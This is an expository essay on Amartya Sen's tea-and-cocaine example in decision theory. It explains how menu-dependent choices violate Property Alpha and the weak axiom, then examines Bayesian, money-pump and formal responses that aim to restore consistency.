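# Sen's tea-and-cocaine example: when a larger menu changes a rational choice

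## The tea invitation and the consistency rule it breaks

The tea-and-cocaine example is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used it in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue against a family of rules that economists had long treated as minimum requirements of rationality. A person gets an invitation to tea from someone he hardly knows. He can have tea or go home, and he chooses tea. But if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the guest declines both and goes home.

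Both decisions look sensible, since the offer of cocaine changes the guest's view of a host he barely knows. But the guest has switched from having tea to going home because of an option he was never going to take, and that switch breaks one of the least demanding rules in the theory of choice.

The example has several versions. In the 1993 text, as Baccelli (2013) reports it in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, the host is a vague acquaintance and the extra offer is a little cocaine. When Sen retold the story in 1997, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he changed the extra offer to heroin and cocaine, which makes the host more alarming but leaves the pattern of choices the same. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) describe a woman who accepts coffee with a man she met a few hours earlier, then decides to go home when he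 mentions that they could also smoke marijuana. Their version puts the two offers one after the other in a single conversation. Sen's wording leaves open whether the guest meets both menus in turn or we are to imagine two separate invitations, and the difference matters a good deal for whether the choices conflict.

### Rules that mention only choices

A menu is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion. Here t stands for having tea with the host, c for taking cocaine with him, and 0 for going home. The smaller menu is {t, 0} and the larger is {t, c, 0}. A choice function C assigns to each menu S the set C(S) of options the person would choose from it. C(S) always contains at least one option, and can contain more than one if several would do equally well.

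A choice function leaves out why a person chooses, and some economists wanted it that way. Older theories of demand explained what people buy by supposing that they maximize utility, which nobody can observe. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he wanted a theory of behaviour with no trace of the concept of utility. I. M. D. Little hoped in 1949 to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour. Baccelli, who cites both statements, adds that scholars dispute whether this ambition drove the technical work that followed.

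That work led to revealed preference, the method of inferring a person's preferences from their choices or, in a stronger version, defining preference by those choices. Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker developed it for consumers with a budget to spend. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) recounts how Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971 extended it to finite menus of any kind of thing. They wanted to know when a choice function is rationalizable, meaning that the person always picks the option on the menu that stands highest in one fixed ranking. The answers are rules that link choices from different menus. One of these rules is Property Alpha, which Bossert and Suzumura call Sen's condition α, so Sen had helped develop the approach he criticized in 1993.

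Property Alpha, or contraction consistency, is this rule:

> If a person chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S, then x ∈ C(S).

Baccelli illustrates the consistency rule with fruit. Someone who chooses the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange also chooses it when there is only an apple and a pear. He finds the rule hard to resist as a standard of rational choice. If the apple was the best of the three, removing the orange should not make the pear a better choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the same rule Chernoff's condition and say that an option a person passes over on a small menu does not become their choice when the menu grows.

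The weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Samuelson's 1938 work, is about pairs of options:

> If a person chooses x and rejects y from one menu, they never choose y and reject x from another menu that contains both.

Property Alpha applies only when one menu contains the other, while the weak axiom applies to any two menus that share two options, even if each menu also has something the other lacks.

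Economists use such rules both as hypotheses about what people will do and as conditions that a rational person's choices have to meet. Sen's example casts doubt on the second use. The dispute is over whether a guest who behaves this way is irrational, not whether a guest might do so.

### How the guest's choices break the rules

The example fixes two values of the guest's choice function:

C({t, 0}) = {t}

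C({t, c, 0}) = {0}

The conflict with Property Alpha takes four steps.

1. The guest chooses 0 from the larger menu {t, c, 0}.
2. The smaller menu {t, 0} is part of the larger one, and 0 is still on it.
3. By Property Alpha, then, 0 belongs to C({t, 0}).
4. But C({t, 0}) contains only t.

The guest's choices also violate the weak axiom, which forbids choosing t over 0 from one menu and 0 over t from another. He chooses t from {t, 0}, but he chooses 0 from the larger menu, which still contains t.

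Indifference between tea and going home can't explain the guest's choices, because an indifferent guest would have both options in his choice set, and this guest has only one each time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that choices like his violate even a weaker version of Chernoff's condition, which allows ties and rules out only a complete reversal between a menu and a larger menu containing it.

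No fixed ranking can produce these choices. The guest picks t alone from {t, 0}, so the ranking would have to place t above 0. He picks 0 from {t, c, 0}, so it would also have to place 0 at least as high as t. No ranking can do both, wherever it places c. Theorists call this menu dependence, meaning that the guest's ranking of tea and home varies with what else is on the menu. The failure is serious for the theory because, as Baccelli notes, every standard form of rationalizability requires Property Alpha, including forms that require less than a fully transitive ranking.

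### Consistent with what?

Sen concluded from the guest's example that nobody can find a set of choices consistent or inconsistent on "purely internal grounds", a phrase that Bossert and Suzumura quote. In the 1993 paper, which was his presidential address to the Econometric Society, he argued that the whole idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because judging whether a choice function is consistent requires referring to something outside choice behaviour, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

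A statement and its denial contradict each other, and we can see this without knowing the speaker's purposes. But a person can accept tea on one occasion and go home on another, so we can find a conflict between these actions only if we assume something about what he wants. If he cares only about tea, going home from the larger menu is a mistake, but the same two choices are consistent with wanting tea in respectable company.

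Baccelli illustrates the point by giving the guest a twin who has the same choice function and initial beliefs but does not care what sort of person he drinks tea with. The twin also accepts tea from the smaller menu and goes home when offered the larger one, but for him this makes no sense. The coherent guest and the incoherent twin differ only in what they want, which the choice function does not record. This is the hardest part of Sen's case to resist, because it does not depend on whether Property Alpha is a good rule.

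Sen also made a stronger claim, that no formal rule of this kind holds for all rational choosers. Baccelli rightly separates the two claims, because neither follows from the other. Even if we always need to know what people want before we can judge their consistency, we might then find that every rational chooser obeys Property Alpha in some form. The stronger claim therefore depends on whether the tea guest and others like him are real exceptions, and Baccelli doubts that they are.

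Sen's criticism extends beyond two axioms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (1995) argues that the idea is bizarre, and the conditions he questions include the strong independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, both standard in the theory of choice under risk and uncertainty. He grants that theorists still have practical reasons to use such conditions, but denies that anyone can defend or even interpret them without referring to something outside the choices themselves. In keeping with this view, the main formal result of the 1993 paper extends Arrow's theorem without imposing any internal consistency on the social choices. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social choice can meet a handful of mild-looking requirements.

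### The restaurant, the apple, the cake and the fast

In 1957, long before Sen's example, the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar choice. A waiter offers a customer steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter then says that the menu left out frog's legs and fried snails by mistake, and the customer orders steak instead. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain it, the customer thinks that a mediocre restaurant would not know how to cook steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs. The added dishes therefore improve his opinion of the kitchen, whereas the offer of cocaine worsened the guest's opinion of the host. Luce and Raiffa wanted to show that reasonable people can break the consistency rules, and Sen drew the broader conclusion about what consistency means.

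Sen's other cases don't involve suspicion. In the passage that Bossert and Suzumura quote, a diner faces a fruit basket with one apple left and, out of decency, takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This violates Property Alpha, because she leaves the same apple that she would have taken from the fuller basket.

Cake gives a more thorough violation. Imagine someone who always takes the slice just below the largest in size, and number the slices x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on from the smallest up. Baccelli, extending a variation of Sen's, writes out the series:

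C({x₀, x₁}) = {x₀}

C({x₀, x₁, x₂}) = {x₁}

C({x₀, …, xₙ}) = {xₙ₋₁}

The polite apple-eater breaks Property Alpha only when one apple is left in the basket, while the cake-eater breaks it whenever the largest slice is removed. Yet anyone can state the cake-eater's rule in a sentence and predict his choices.

The fasting case is harder to pin down. A person who could eat well chooses to fast. If the only alternative to fasting is to eat a little and stay half-starved, the same person may eat the little there is, because there is no longer a proper meal to refuse. Sen speaks here of the freedom to reject. Baccelli finds a cleaner version in Sen's 1997 article. A liberal reader under an authoritarian government might read the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but read nothing when the official paper is the only one, because he does not want the government to choose for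 him.

### Changed information and changed criteria

In all these cases, the chooser cares about something the option's name leaves out, such as how well the kitchen cooks the steak or who is pouring the tea. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the cases still divide into two kinds, depending on what varies with the menu.

In the tea and restaurant cases, the menu changes the chooser's information. The guest wants to avoid the company of drug users, and the customer wants a well-cooked steak. Neither aim refers to a menu. The menu matters only because the chooser is unsure whether an option meets the aim, and the list of options is evidence about that. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu, meaning what the chooser can learn from which options are on offer.

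In the apple and cake cases, the criterion itself depends on the menu. The rules "do not take the last fruit of its kind" and "take the second-largest slice" have no meaning until we know what other fruit or slices are available. The fast and the newspaper seem to belong here as well, since a person can refuse a good meal only if one is on offer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not discuss these two cases.

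Luce and Raiffa also gave a case of this kind, in which an arbitrator weighs how far each of two parties falls short of the best they could have got. To use invented numbers, suppose the parties can divide 10 units of utility freely and the arbitrator gives them 5 each, so that each falls 5 short. If the first party's share is then capped at 5, an even split would give her the most she could get, while the second party would still fall 5 short. An arbitrator who wants both to bear some of the shortfall might instead choose 2.5 for the first party and 7.5 for the second, leaving each 2.5 short. He would then be rejecting the even split he chose from the larger menu, although it is still available on the smaller one.

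Better information would remove one kind of violation but not the other. A guest who already knew about the host's cocaine would choose to go home whichever menu he was offered, so his choices would satisfy Property Alpha. The diner can already see every apple in the fruit basket when she leaves the last one, so better information would not change her choice.

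## What the guest learns, and whether the choices conflict

One set of values and one rule for revising beliefs are enough to produce both of the guest's choices. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that tea with a decent host is worth 10 to the guest and tea with a bad host is worth −40. Going home is worth 0, and taking cocaine is worth −100 whoever the host is. If p is the chance that the host is bad, the expected value of tea is

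10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

so tea beats going home as long as p is below 20%.

Now suppose 5% of hosts are bad, and that bad hosts offer cocaine half the time and decent ones 0.5% of the time. Out of 100,000 hosts, 5,000 are bad and 2,500 of those offer cocaine, while 95,000 are decent and 475 of those offer it. So 2,500 of the 2,975 hosts who offer cocaine are bad, as are 2,500 of the 97,025 who don't. Following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the guest raises his estimate that the host is bad from 5% to about 84% if the host offers cocaine, and lowers it to about 2.6% if the host doesn't.

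| What the host offers | Chance that the host is bad | Expected value of tea | Guest's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 2.6% | 8.7 | Tea |
| Tea and cocaine | 84% | −32 | Home |

The guest's choice depends little on the exact figures. He would still leave even if decent hosts offered cocaine as often as 10% of the time. He would stay only if the offer were weak evidence that the host was bad.

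The guest would also do worse by obeying Property Alpha, which here means making the same choice from both menus. Before he knows what the host will offer, always staying for tea is worth 7.5 to him, always going home is worth 0, and staying unless there is cocaine is worth about 8.45.

The model simplifies the story by giving the guest a 5% suspicion from the start. Baccelli points out that the guest may feel no doubt about the host until the offer of cocaine, when he realizes how little he knows the man. In that case he has no earlier probability to revise, and Bayes' rule describes his change of mind less well. He still wants the same things from an afternoon's company before and after the offer.

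### When the order of the menus matters

The model compares a host who offers only tea with one who offers both tea and cocaine. If a guest gets both menus in the same house, the order matters.

If the guest sees the smaller menu first, he accepts tea and then leaves when the host brings out the cocaine, as in Sen's example. But suppose the host offers tea and cocaine at the outset and then puts the cocaine away. The menu is now {t, 0}, from which the guest was supposed to choose tea, but he still thinks there is an 84% chance that the host is bad, and he goes home. He has chosen 0 from both menus, so Property Alpha holds. Baccelli, who raised this objection in 2013 and knew of no earlier version, adds that the conflict also disappears if the guest sees both menus at once or can revise his first choice.

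A choice function doesn't record the order in which the guest sees the menus, so Baccelli thinks we should write it down only after the guest has seen them all and learned what he can from them. Otherwise its values may not be settled. Baccelli imagines a diner who keeps kosher and who, like Luce and Raiffa's customer, switches from fish to steak when a longer menu raises his opinion of the kitchen. The diner then sees cheese on a still longer menu, realizes that the kitchen serves both meat and dairy, and goes back to fish. If we asked him at each stage what he would choose from the original menu, he would say fish, then steak, then fish again.

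Baccelli admits that the objection assumes there is one real situation, which the guest comes to understand better through the various menus. We could instead treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation. The guest can then consistently say that he would stay if this acquaintance offered only tea and leave if he offered cocaine too. But Baccelli doubts that this reading would help Sen. The example challenges Property Alpha more strongly if only the menu changes. If the world changes too, a defender of the rule can attribute the switch to that change.

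The hypothetical reading fits the definition of a choice function well, because the function records what a person would choose from menus he may never face. But Baccelli is right about its drawback. In the model, 97% of the hosts who offer only tea are decent and 84% of those who offer both are bad, so the guest is comparing his prospects with two very different groups of hosts. Property Alpha seemed hard to resist because taking away an orange does nothing to an apple, but the guest can infer a lot about what tea with a host will be like from whether the host has cocaine to offer.

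### What survives of Sen's two claims

Because of the order objection, Baccelli thinks the guest's case gives little support to Sen's claim that every formal rule of consistency has exceptions. This exception disappears once the guest's beliefs are stable. Baccelli suggests that a coherent chooser always obeys Property Alpha in some form, though we may not know in advance which description of the options will show this. The objection doesn't apply to the polite diner, who leaves the last apple whichever basket she sees first. He answers that case by redescribing her options.

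He fully accepts Sen's other claim, that a consistency rule has force only given some assumption about what the person wants. He supports it with the example of the twin who doesn't care about company. In the model, the twin also arrives at 84% when the cocaine appears, but tea is worth 10 to him with any host, so he loses 10 by leaving.

Baccelli also takes the twins as evidence that preferences help settle which options count as the same, and don't come in only after beliefs have settled it. The host's character makes two cups of tea different options for one man but not for the other. The theorems of revealed preference need Property Alpha to hold generally, but a strict defender of internal consistency can then protect it from cases like the guest's only by appealing to what people want, which the method was supposed to do without.

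### Can anyone exploit the guest?

Another defence of consistency rules is that people who break them may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together return them to where they began with less money. If breaking Property Alpha exposed people to money pumps, they would have a reason to obey it even if each of their choices looked sensible on its own.

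Suppose someone wants tea when there is no cocaine and wants to go home when there is, but has no reason for the difference. He starts with a place at the tea table. A trader puts cocaine on the menu and charges him 1 to swap tea for going home, then takes the cocaine away and charges him 1 to swap back. He pays both times, so after ten rounds he has lost 20 and is back at the tea table.

The trader can't do this to the guest, who pays to change his mind at most once. When the cocaine appears, he pays 1 to leave because tea is now worth −32 to him. When the cocaine is withdrawn, he still remembers the offer, so he won't pay to come back.

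The guest can still lose money. Suppose he pays 1 for a place at the table before he knows what the host will offer, then pays another 1 to leave when the cocaine comes out, so that he ends up where he started with 2 less. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets conditions that a money pump must meet before it counts against anyone's rationality, and this one doesn't meet them. The chooser must know the whole series of offers in advance and keep the same preferences throughout, and the exploiter can't rely on knowing more than the chooser. If only the exploiter knew that the cocaine was coming, the guest lost money because he knew less. If the guest had known too, he would not have bought the place. If neither knew, the purchase was a good bet that turned out badly, since it was worth about 7.4 to him even after allowing for both charges.

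A money-pump argument also needs a situation that could arise. To keep the guest paying, the trader would have to offer him tea with a host who has not mentioned cocaine, after the host has mentioned it, which is impossible. Gustafsson discusses a similar difficulty with someone who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over home because staying in would then be cowardly. Nobody can offer her a choice between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, because mountaineering would be an alternative too. He instead builds the trades around what she may reasonably care about, which is cowardice and not the list of alternatives. The guest cares about whose company he keeps. If the trader offers him tea with a host he knows to be decent, and somebody else down the road has the cocaine,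 he will have tea whether or not the cocaine is available, so the trader has nothing to exploit.

### Changes of mind that cost money

Sometimes, though, changing one's mind after learning something does expose a person to a money pump. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe one such kind of reversal in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Their argument is aimed at people who care whether the odds of a bet are known, but this step of it applies more widely.

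In a simple case, a woman holds X and prefers it to Y. She is about to find out whether a proposition E is true, and she knows that she will then prefer Y to X either way. She can pay a small sum now to commit to X, or wait and choose freely after she finds out. She foresees that she will choose Y if she waits, so she pays. Yet she could have kept X without paying, by waiting and then declining to swap.

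Let X be tea, Y going home, and E the proposition that the host offers cocaine. Before he knows the menu, the guest prefers tea, which is worth 7.5. He will prefer to go home if the host offers cocaine, and will want tea even more if the host doesn't. Only the offer of cocaine reverses his preference, so the pump doesn't work on him. He would even pay up to about 0.95 to see the menu before committing, whereas the woman in the example pays to avoid choosing after she hears the news.

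### A standard that does not require Property Alpha

These failures don't rule out a better exploitation argument for Property Alpha. Arif Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, gives reasons to doubt that one could establish it in general. He asks when we could talk a person out of their choices by appealing only to their own aims. He looks at decision trees, in which each choice leads either to an outcome or to another choice.

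For any tree T, let T* be the set of all outcomes that the person could reach in it. C(T*) is then what they would choose if they could pick directly from those outcomes, and C*(T) is the set of outcomes that their step-by-step choices might lead to. In Ahmed's definition, a choice function is rational if and only if

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every tree T.

The test is whether the person ever ends up with something they would have turned down at the start. If so, they can see that their own choices are defeating their aims. Otherwise, they can dismiss the complaint that their choices look odd.

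People can pass the test and still break Property Alpha. In one of Ahmed's examples, relabelled here, a woman chooses among x, y and z as follows:

C({x, y, z}) = {x, y}

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({y, z}) = {y}

C({x, z}) = {z}

She would accept y from the full menu but not from {x, y}, which breaks the rule. Even so, however we divide the three options into smaller menus, at least one menu contains y, and from any menu containing y she takes only x or y. She accepts both from the full menu, so she can always reach an outcome she is happy with by choosing a menu that contains y.

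Gustafsson would object that her preferences between pairs run in a circle, from x over y to y over z to z over x. He has a money pump for such people that works even if they think ahead. She starts with x, and a trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. The first offer is x⁻, which is x minus a small fee, and she still prefers it to y. The second is y and the third is z. At the last stage she would accept z, because she prefers it to x. She foresees this, so she would accept y at the second stage, because she prefers it to z. She foresees that too, so she accepts x⁻ at the first stage. She ends up with x minus the fee, though she could have kept x by refusing every offer.

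Ahmed rejects this kind of reasoning. At each stage the chooser compares only the two outcomes she expects, when she should ask which of them she would accept from everything still within reach. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, which he calls self-regulation, and replies with a pump that uses chance events. In that pump, every course open to the chooser leads to something she would not have picked directly, so the policy gives her no reason to refuse the trade. Neither argument is conclusive, but Gustafsson assumes that a preference between two foreseen outcomes determines the choice whatever else is on the menu, and someone who already doubts Property Alpha has little reason to grant that.

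The guest prefers tea to going home and prefers either to cocaine. These preferences aren't circular, so a pump for circular preferences can't catch him. But Ahmed's example doesn't help him, because it depends on the woman being willing to take either of two options from the full menu, and the guest would take only one. Ahmed's definition requires anyone who would accept only one option from a menu to choose it from every smaller menu that contains it. To catch someone who doesn't, we can put the smaller menu on one branch of a tree and all the remaining options on the other. They choose something else on the first branch, and the option is missing from the second.

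For the guest's choices, the tree is {{t, 0}, {c}}. He first chooses between taking the cocaine and entering a room where he can have tea or go home. He would choose to go home if all three outcomes were on one menu. But if he chooses tea whenever the menu is {t, 0}, he will have tea if he enters the room and cocaine if he doesn't, so he misses the outcome he wanted either way. A person who switches for no reason really is in this position. If he thinks ahead, he will pay a small sum to be sent straight home, though he could have entered the room and walked out for free.

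The guest goes into the room knowing that the host has cocaine, so he goes home without paying anybody. The first version of Ahmed's definition can't represent this, because it covers only cases without relevant uncertainty and so assigns one choice to {t, 0} wherever it appears. In an appendix, Ahmed extends the definition by attaching to each point in the tree a set E of the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out. A choice between tea and home after an offer of cocaine is then a different point from the same choice without one, and the guest can choose differently at each. The exploitation argument for Property Alpha therefore works against someone who accepts only one option from each menu, provided that what they know stays the same from one menu to the next, which it doesn't in Sen's example.

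Peter Hammond's 1988 principle of consequentialism is stricter than Ahmed's test. As Ahmed restates it, the outcomes of a person's step-by-step choices must be exactly those they would accept in a direct choice, so that C*(T) = C(T*). Baccelli notes that someone breaks a form of this principle if they choose differently from the same menu depending on where it comes in the tree, and that Sen thinks some such choices are defensible. The guest seems to choose this way, since he takes tea from {t, 0} on an ordinary visit but goes home when he faces the same menu after an offer of cocaine. But Hammond's trees also include natural nodes, where the person learns something without making a choice. If we put the host's offer at a natural node, the best plan the guest could make in advance is to stay unless there is cocaine. He does the same when he decides step by step, so his behaviour fits even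 Hammond's principle.

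## Formal ways to restore consistency

Hammond's decision trees can accommodate the guest's behavior because they include the moment when the cocaine appears. A choice function lists only menus and the choices made from them, so economists who want it to accommodate the same behavior have had to change what counts as an option, what counts as a menu, or how many rankings one person may have.

They want to recover the link between choice and a single ranking, which Sen stated as a theorem in his 1997 article. Take a finite list of options and a choice function that covers every menu we can form from it. The choices fit one ranking that stays the same from menu to menu exactly when they satisfy Property Alpha and a companion rule for growing menus, Property Gamma:

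If a person chooses the same option from each of two menus, they also choose it from the combined menu. In symbols, if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

The ranking covers every pair of options and has no cycles of strict preference, but it may not be transitive. For example, someone could prefer x to y and y to z but be indifferent between x and z.

Gamma adds a requirement beyond Alpha only when a person can be willing to take more than one option from a menu. Suppose a woman would take either option from any pair among x, y and z, but only y from all three. She satisfies Alpha but breaks Gamma, because she accepts x from {x, y} and from {x, z} but not from the combined menu. For people who always pick exactly one option, Alpha alone is enough, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) note in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*.

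The guest also violates Gamma if we assume he would take tea over cocaine when he couldn't leave. He would then pick t from {t, 0} and from {t, c}, but go home when the menu is {t, c, 0}.

### Writing the whole menu into each option

The bluntest way to restore consistency is to make the menu part of what the person chooses. Tea becomes two options, "tea from {t, 0}" and "tea from {t, c, 0}", and going home splits in the same way. No rewritten menu contains another, so Alpha never applies, and no two menus share an option, so the weak axiom never applies either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that violating either rule then becomes logically impossible, so the rules are no longer interesting. One of them vaguely remembers a similar proposal in an unpublished paper by Stig Kanger.

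Redefining options by menu makes anyone's choices consistent, including those of the man who keeps paying to leave the tea table and come back, as well as the guest's. Sen recognized this problem. In a passage that Jullien (2013) quotes in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, he grants that tea may no longer be the same thing to the chooser once the menu has changed. But he calls it "quite hopeless" to define options that way if we want to compare choices across menus, because the definitions change with the menus.

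His reply is decisive against descriptions that include everything, but a defender of Alpha can use descriptions that include only some facts. Describing the cake-eater's slices only by weight leaves out how they rank in size, which his rule refers to. If we describe them as "the largest" and "the next largest", he makes the same choice every time. The description should include the facts that a person's rule refers to, such as "the last apple in the basket", and leave out verdicts such as "the rude choice", which belong to the person's preferences.

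Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, tries to say exactly when an option stays the same. It can't be when all its objective characteristics match, since no two options have the same place and time. Nor are those characteristics always what people respond to: a buyer treats two identical paintings differently if he believes that one is a forgery. Hudík therefore represents each option as a list x of perceived characteristics, and adds a matrix R with a 1 on the diagonal for each characteristic that the person attends to and a 0 for each one they ignore. Two options x′ and x″ are the same for that person if and only if

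x′R = x″R.

Suppose the guest perceives three things about a cup of tea: the drink, the probable character of the host and the day of the week. He attends only to the drink and the host, so the offer of cocaine makes tea a different option for him, but a change of day does not. Baccelli's twin, who doesn't care about company, attends only to the drink. For him, tea is the same option on both menus, so his choices still violate Alpha. Hudík's definition therefore distinguishes between the two men, which the whole-menu description could not do.

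It does this by including preferences in the description of the options. Hudík states that being indifferent between two things means seeing them as the same, so anyone who distinguishes two options must strictly prefer one of them. He also lists social appropriateness among the characteristics of the last apple, a judgment that a cautious defender of Alpha would leave out of the description.

### Splitting tea only where the prospect changes

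Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a general method in which the theorist decides how finely to describe the options. For each option x, the theorist groups together the menus on which choosing x is essentially the same choice, then replaces x with a separate option for each group. When the menu carries information, as it does for the guest, two menus belong in the same group if x offers the chooser the same uncertain prospect on both.

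They work this out for the steak in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant, and the same approach applies directly to tea. Let t₁ be tea with a host who is probably decent and t₂ tea with a host who is probably bad. The offer of cocaine, c, doesn't change what going home is like, so going home remains a single option, 0. The smaller menu becomes {t₁, 0} and the larger one {t₂, c, 0}, and a single ranking produces both choices: t₁ first, then 0, then t₂, then c.

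Since {t₁, 0} is no longer a subset of {t₂, c, 0}, Alpha no longer applies to the two menus that caused the problem, but it still applies to others. Let b stand for having a biscuit without tea, and suppose that the guest learns nothing about his host from an offer of biscuits.

| Menu as first written | Menu after the split | What the guest does, or what Alpha requires |
|---|---|---|
| {t, 0} | {t₁, 0} | He has tea |
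| {t, c, 0} | {t₂, c, 0} | He goes home |
| {c, 0} | {c, 0} | He must go home |
| {t, b, 0} | {t₁, b, 0} | He must not go home |

A guest who stays for tea but leaves when the host brings out biscuits therefore breaks the rule even after the split.

The test is fragile because being offered biscuits probably also affects the guest's opinion of the host. If the offer lowers his suspicion that the host is bad from 2.6% to 2.5%, tea is strictly speaking a new prospect, and the biscuit menu no longer tests Alpha either. We can restore the test by assuming that the guest doesn't like tea less when the host is less likely to be bad, so that if he chooses tea over going home at 2.6%, he should also do so at 2.5%. But then we are testing Alpha together with a theory of how he values prospects.

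Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that choices satisfying Alpha, the weak axiom or rationalizability by a ranking still satisfy it after the theorist splits options. But choices that violated even Alpha can also satisfy all of these conditions after a split. If the theorist never splits anything, she has the standard theory, and if she splits every option for every menu, she returns to the whole-menu description, where any choice function fits a ranking. The method therefore rules out choices only to the extent that her reasons for splitting limit which options she splits.

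The same method handles the last apple, with a different test for which menus belong together. Taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of three count as the same option, because neither is taking the last one. Menus belong together only if they match in the facts the norm refers to, so equal rudeness isn't enough. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a party where it is rude to take the only pear, and just as rude to take any pear once the hostess has said she grew the apples herself. They count these as two different options because different facts make them rude.

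### Uncertain outcomes and forbidden options

Bossert and Suzumura handle the tea and apple examples with separate methods. For tea, they distinguish the offers the guest chooses from and the outcomes he cares about. One offer can lead to several outcomes. Accepting tea leads to "clean tea" in a house without cocaine and "tainted tea" in a house where people take cocaine. The guest ranks clean tea first, then going home, then tainted tea, then taking cocaine.

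When the host offers only tea, accepting could lead to either kind, so the guest is choosing between the sets {clean tea, tainted tea} and {home}. When the host offers cocaine too, clean tea is no longer possible and accepting leads to {tainted tea} for certain. His choices make sense if he ranks the sets like this:

{clean tea, tainted tea} above {home} above {tainted tea}

The second step follows from his ranking of the outcomes, but the first depends on how he deals with uncertainty. A guest who judged each set by its worst member would go home from both menus, while one who judged by the best member would behave like Sen's guest. For the details, Bossert and Suzumura refer to Bossert's *Choices, consequences, and rationality* (2001), which develops a theory of revealed preference for such cases without using probabilities. In that theory, choices are rational if the chosen sets are the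 best available under some ranking of outcomes and some rule for extending that ranking to sets of outcomes. There is more than one way to do this, as Bossert and Suzumura illustrate in *Rationality, External Norms and the Epistemic Value of Menus* (2008).

One way to restore consistency in the apple example is to keep the options as they are but remove from the menu those that a norm forbids. A norm is a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids from that menu. "Do not take the last apple" forbids the apple when the diner can have one apple or nothing, but it doesn't forbid any option when there are two apples. The diner then chooses the best of the remaining options. With one apple, only "nothing" remains, so we can't infer from her choice whether she likes apples. With two, she takes one, and a ranking that puts apples above "nothing" fits both choices.

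Sen had come close to this idea in 1997. He described a person who first restricts a menu S to a permissible part K(S) and then looks for the best options in it, and he gave axioms for choice under such self-imposed constraints. Bossert and Suzumura add the link to revealed preference. They count x as revealed at least as good as y if the person chooses x from some menu on which the norm permits y. Their basic theorem says that choices fit some preference relation, given the norm, exactly when the following condition holds:

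> If the norm permits x on a menu and x is revealed at least as good as every permitted option there, the person chooses x from that menu.

Two further theorems place stronger conditions on the preference relation. One requires it to be transitive, so chains of choices also reveal preferences. Choosing x over y on one menu and y over z on another reveals that x is at least as good as z. The other theorem uses a weaker condition, requiring only that no cycle of comparisons contains a strict preference. When the norm forbids nothing, all three theorems reduce to the classical theory without norms.

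Bossert and Suzumura are right to explain the tea example by uncertainty rather than a norm. A norm forbidding tea whenever cocaine is on the menu could also account for the guest's choice, but it would require him to leave even if he knew the host was decent.

The theorems place almost no limits on what a norm can be, so this device, like the whole-menu description, can fit any choices. For any choice function, however senseless, the norm can forbid every option that the person doesn't choose. Only the chosen options then remain on each menu, and a ranking that is indifferent between everything fits perfectly. The theorems are informative only if we know the norm from somewhere other than the choices. In that case they can reveal inconsistent choices, because the person must choose the same thing from any two menus that the norm reduces to the same list.

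Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the device also assumes people always obey the norm. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, although he would leave the last pear. He gives the norm some weight but doesn't always follow it. It also doesn't seem natural to say that anything is forbidden to Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, who weighs how far each party falls short. Splitting the options can represent both cases, because the ranking can then include the trade-off between the mango and the bad manners.

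### More than one ranking

Kalai and colleagues leave the options and menus unchanged but allow the person several rankings. A set of rankings explains a choice function if, for every menu, at least one of the rankings places the chosen option above the others on that menu. They consider an explanation more meaningful when it needs fewer rankings.

Two are enough for the restaurant, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, and they connect this case with Sen's epistemic value of a menu. Two are also enough for the guest:

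- without cocaine: t above 0 above c
- with cocaine: 0 above t above c

Two rankings seem to describe the invited person's change of mind accurately. But Kalai and colleagues also prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function over N options, provided that the person picks exactly one option from each menu. Two rankings can therefore explain any such pattern of choices among three options.

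The proof shows how little such a fit can mean. Pick an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu, say t. For each other option, write a ranking with that option first and t second. For the guest, this gives:

- 0 above t above c
- c above t above 0

Two rankings are enough to fit every choice he makes. One puts 0 first, the other puts c first, and both put t second. If he chooses 0 or c from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains it. If he chooses t, at least one of 0 and c must be missing, since he doesn't choose t from the full menu. The ranking that puts the missing option first then explains his choice, because t is the next best option. On this account, he chooses tea from {t, 0} because he would most like cocaine and it isn't available. The two rankings therefore imply that he sometimes wants cocaine more than anything else on offer.

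With three options, there are 24 ways to choose one from every menu of two or more. Six of them fit a single ranking. The other 18 violate Alpha, but each can be explained with two rankings.

Larger sets of options make the method more informative. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. If two rankings fit a customer's choices from every possible menu drawn from 30 dishes, that is remarkable, because almost any other pattern would need 29 rankings.

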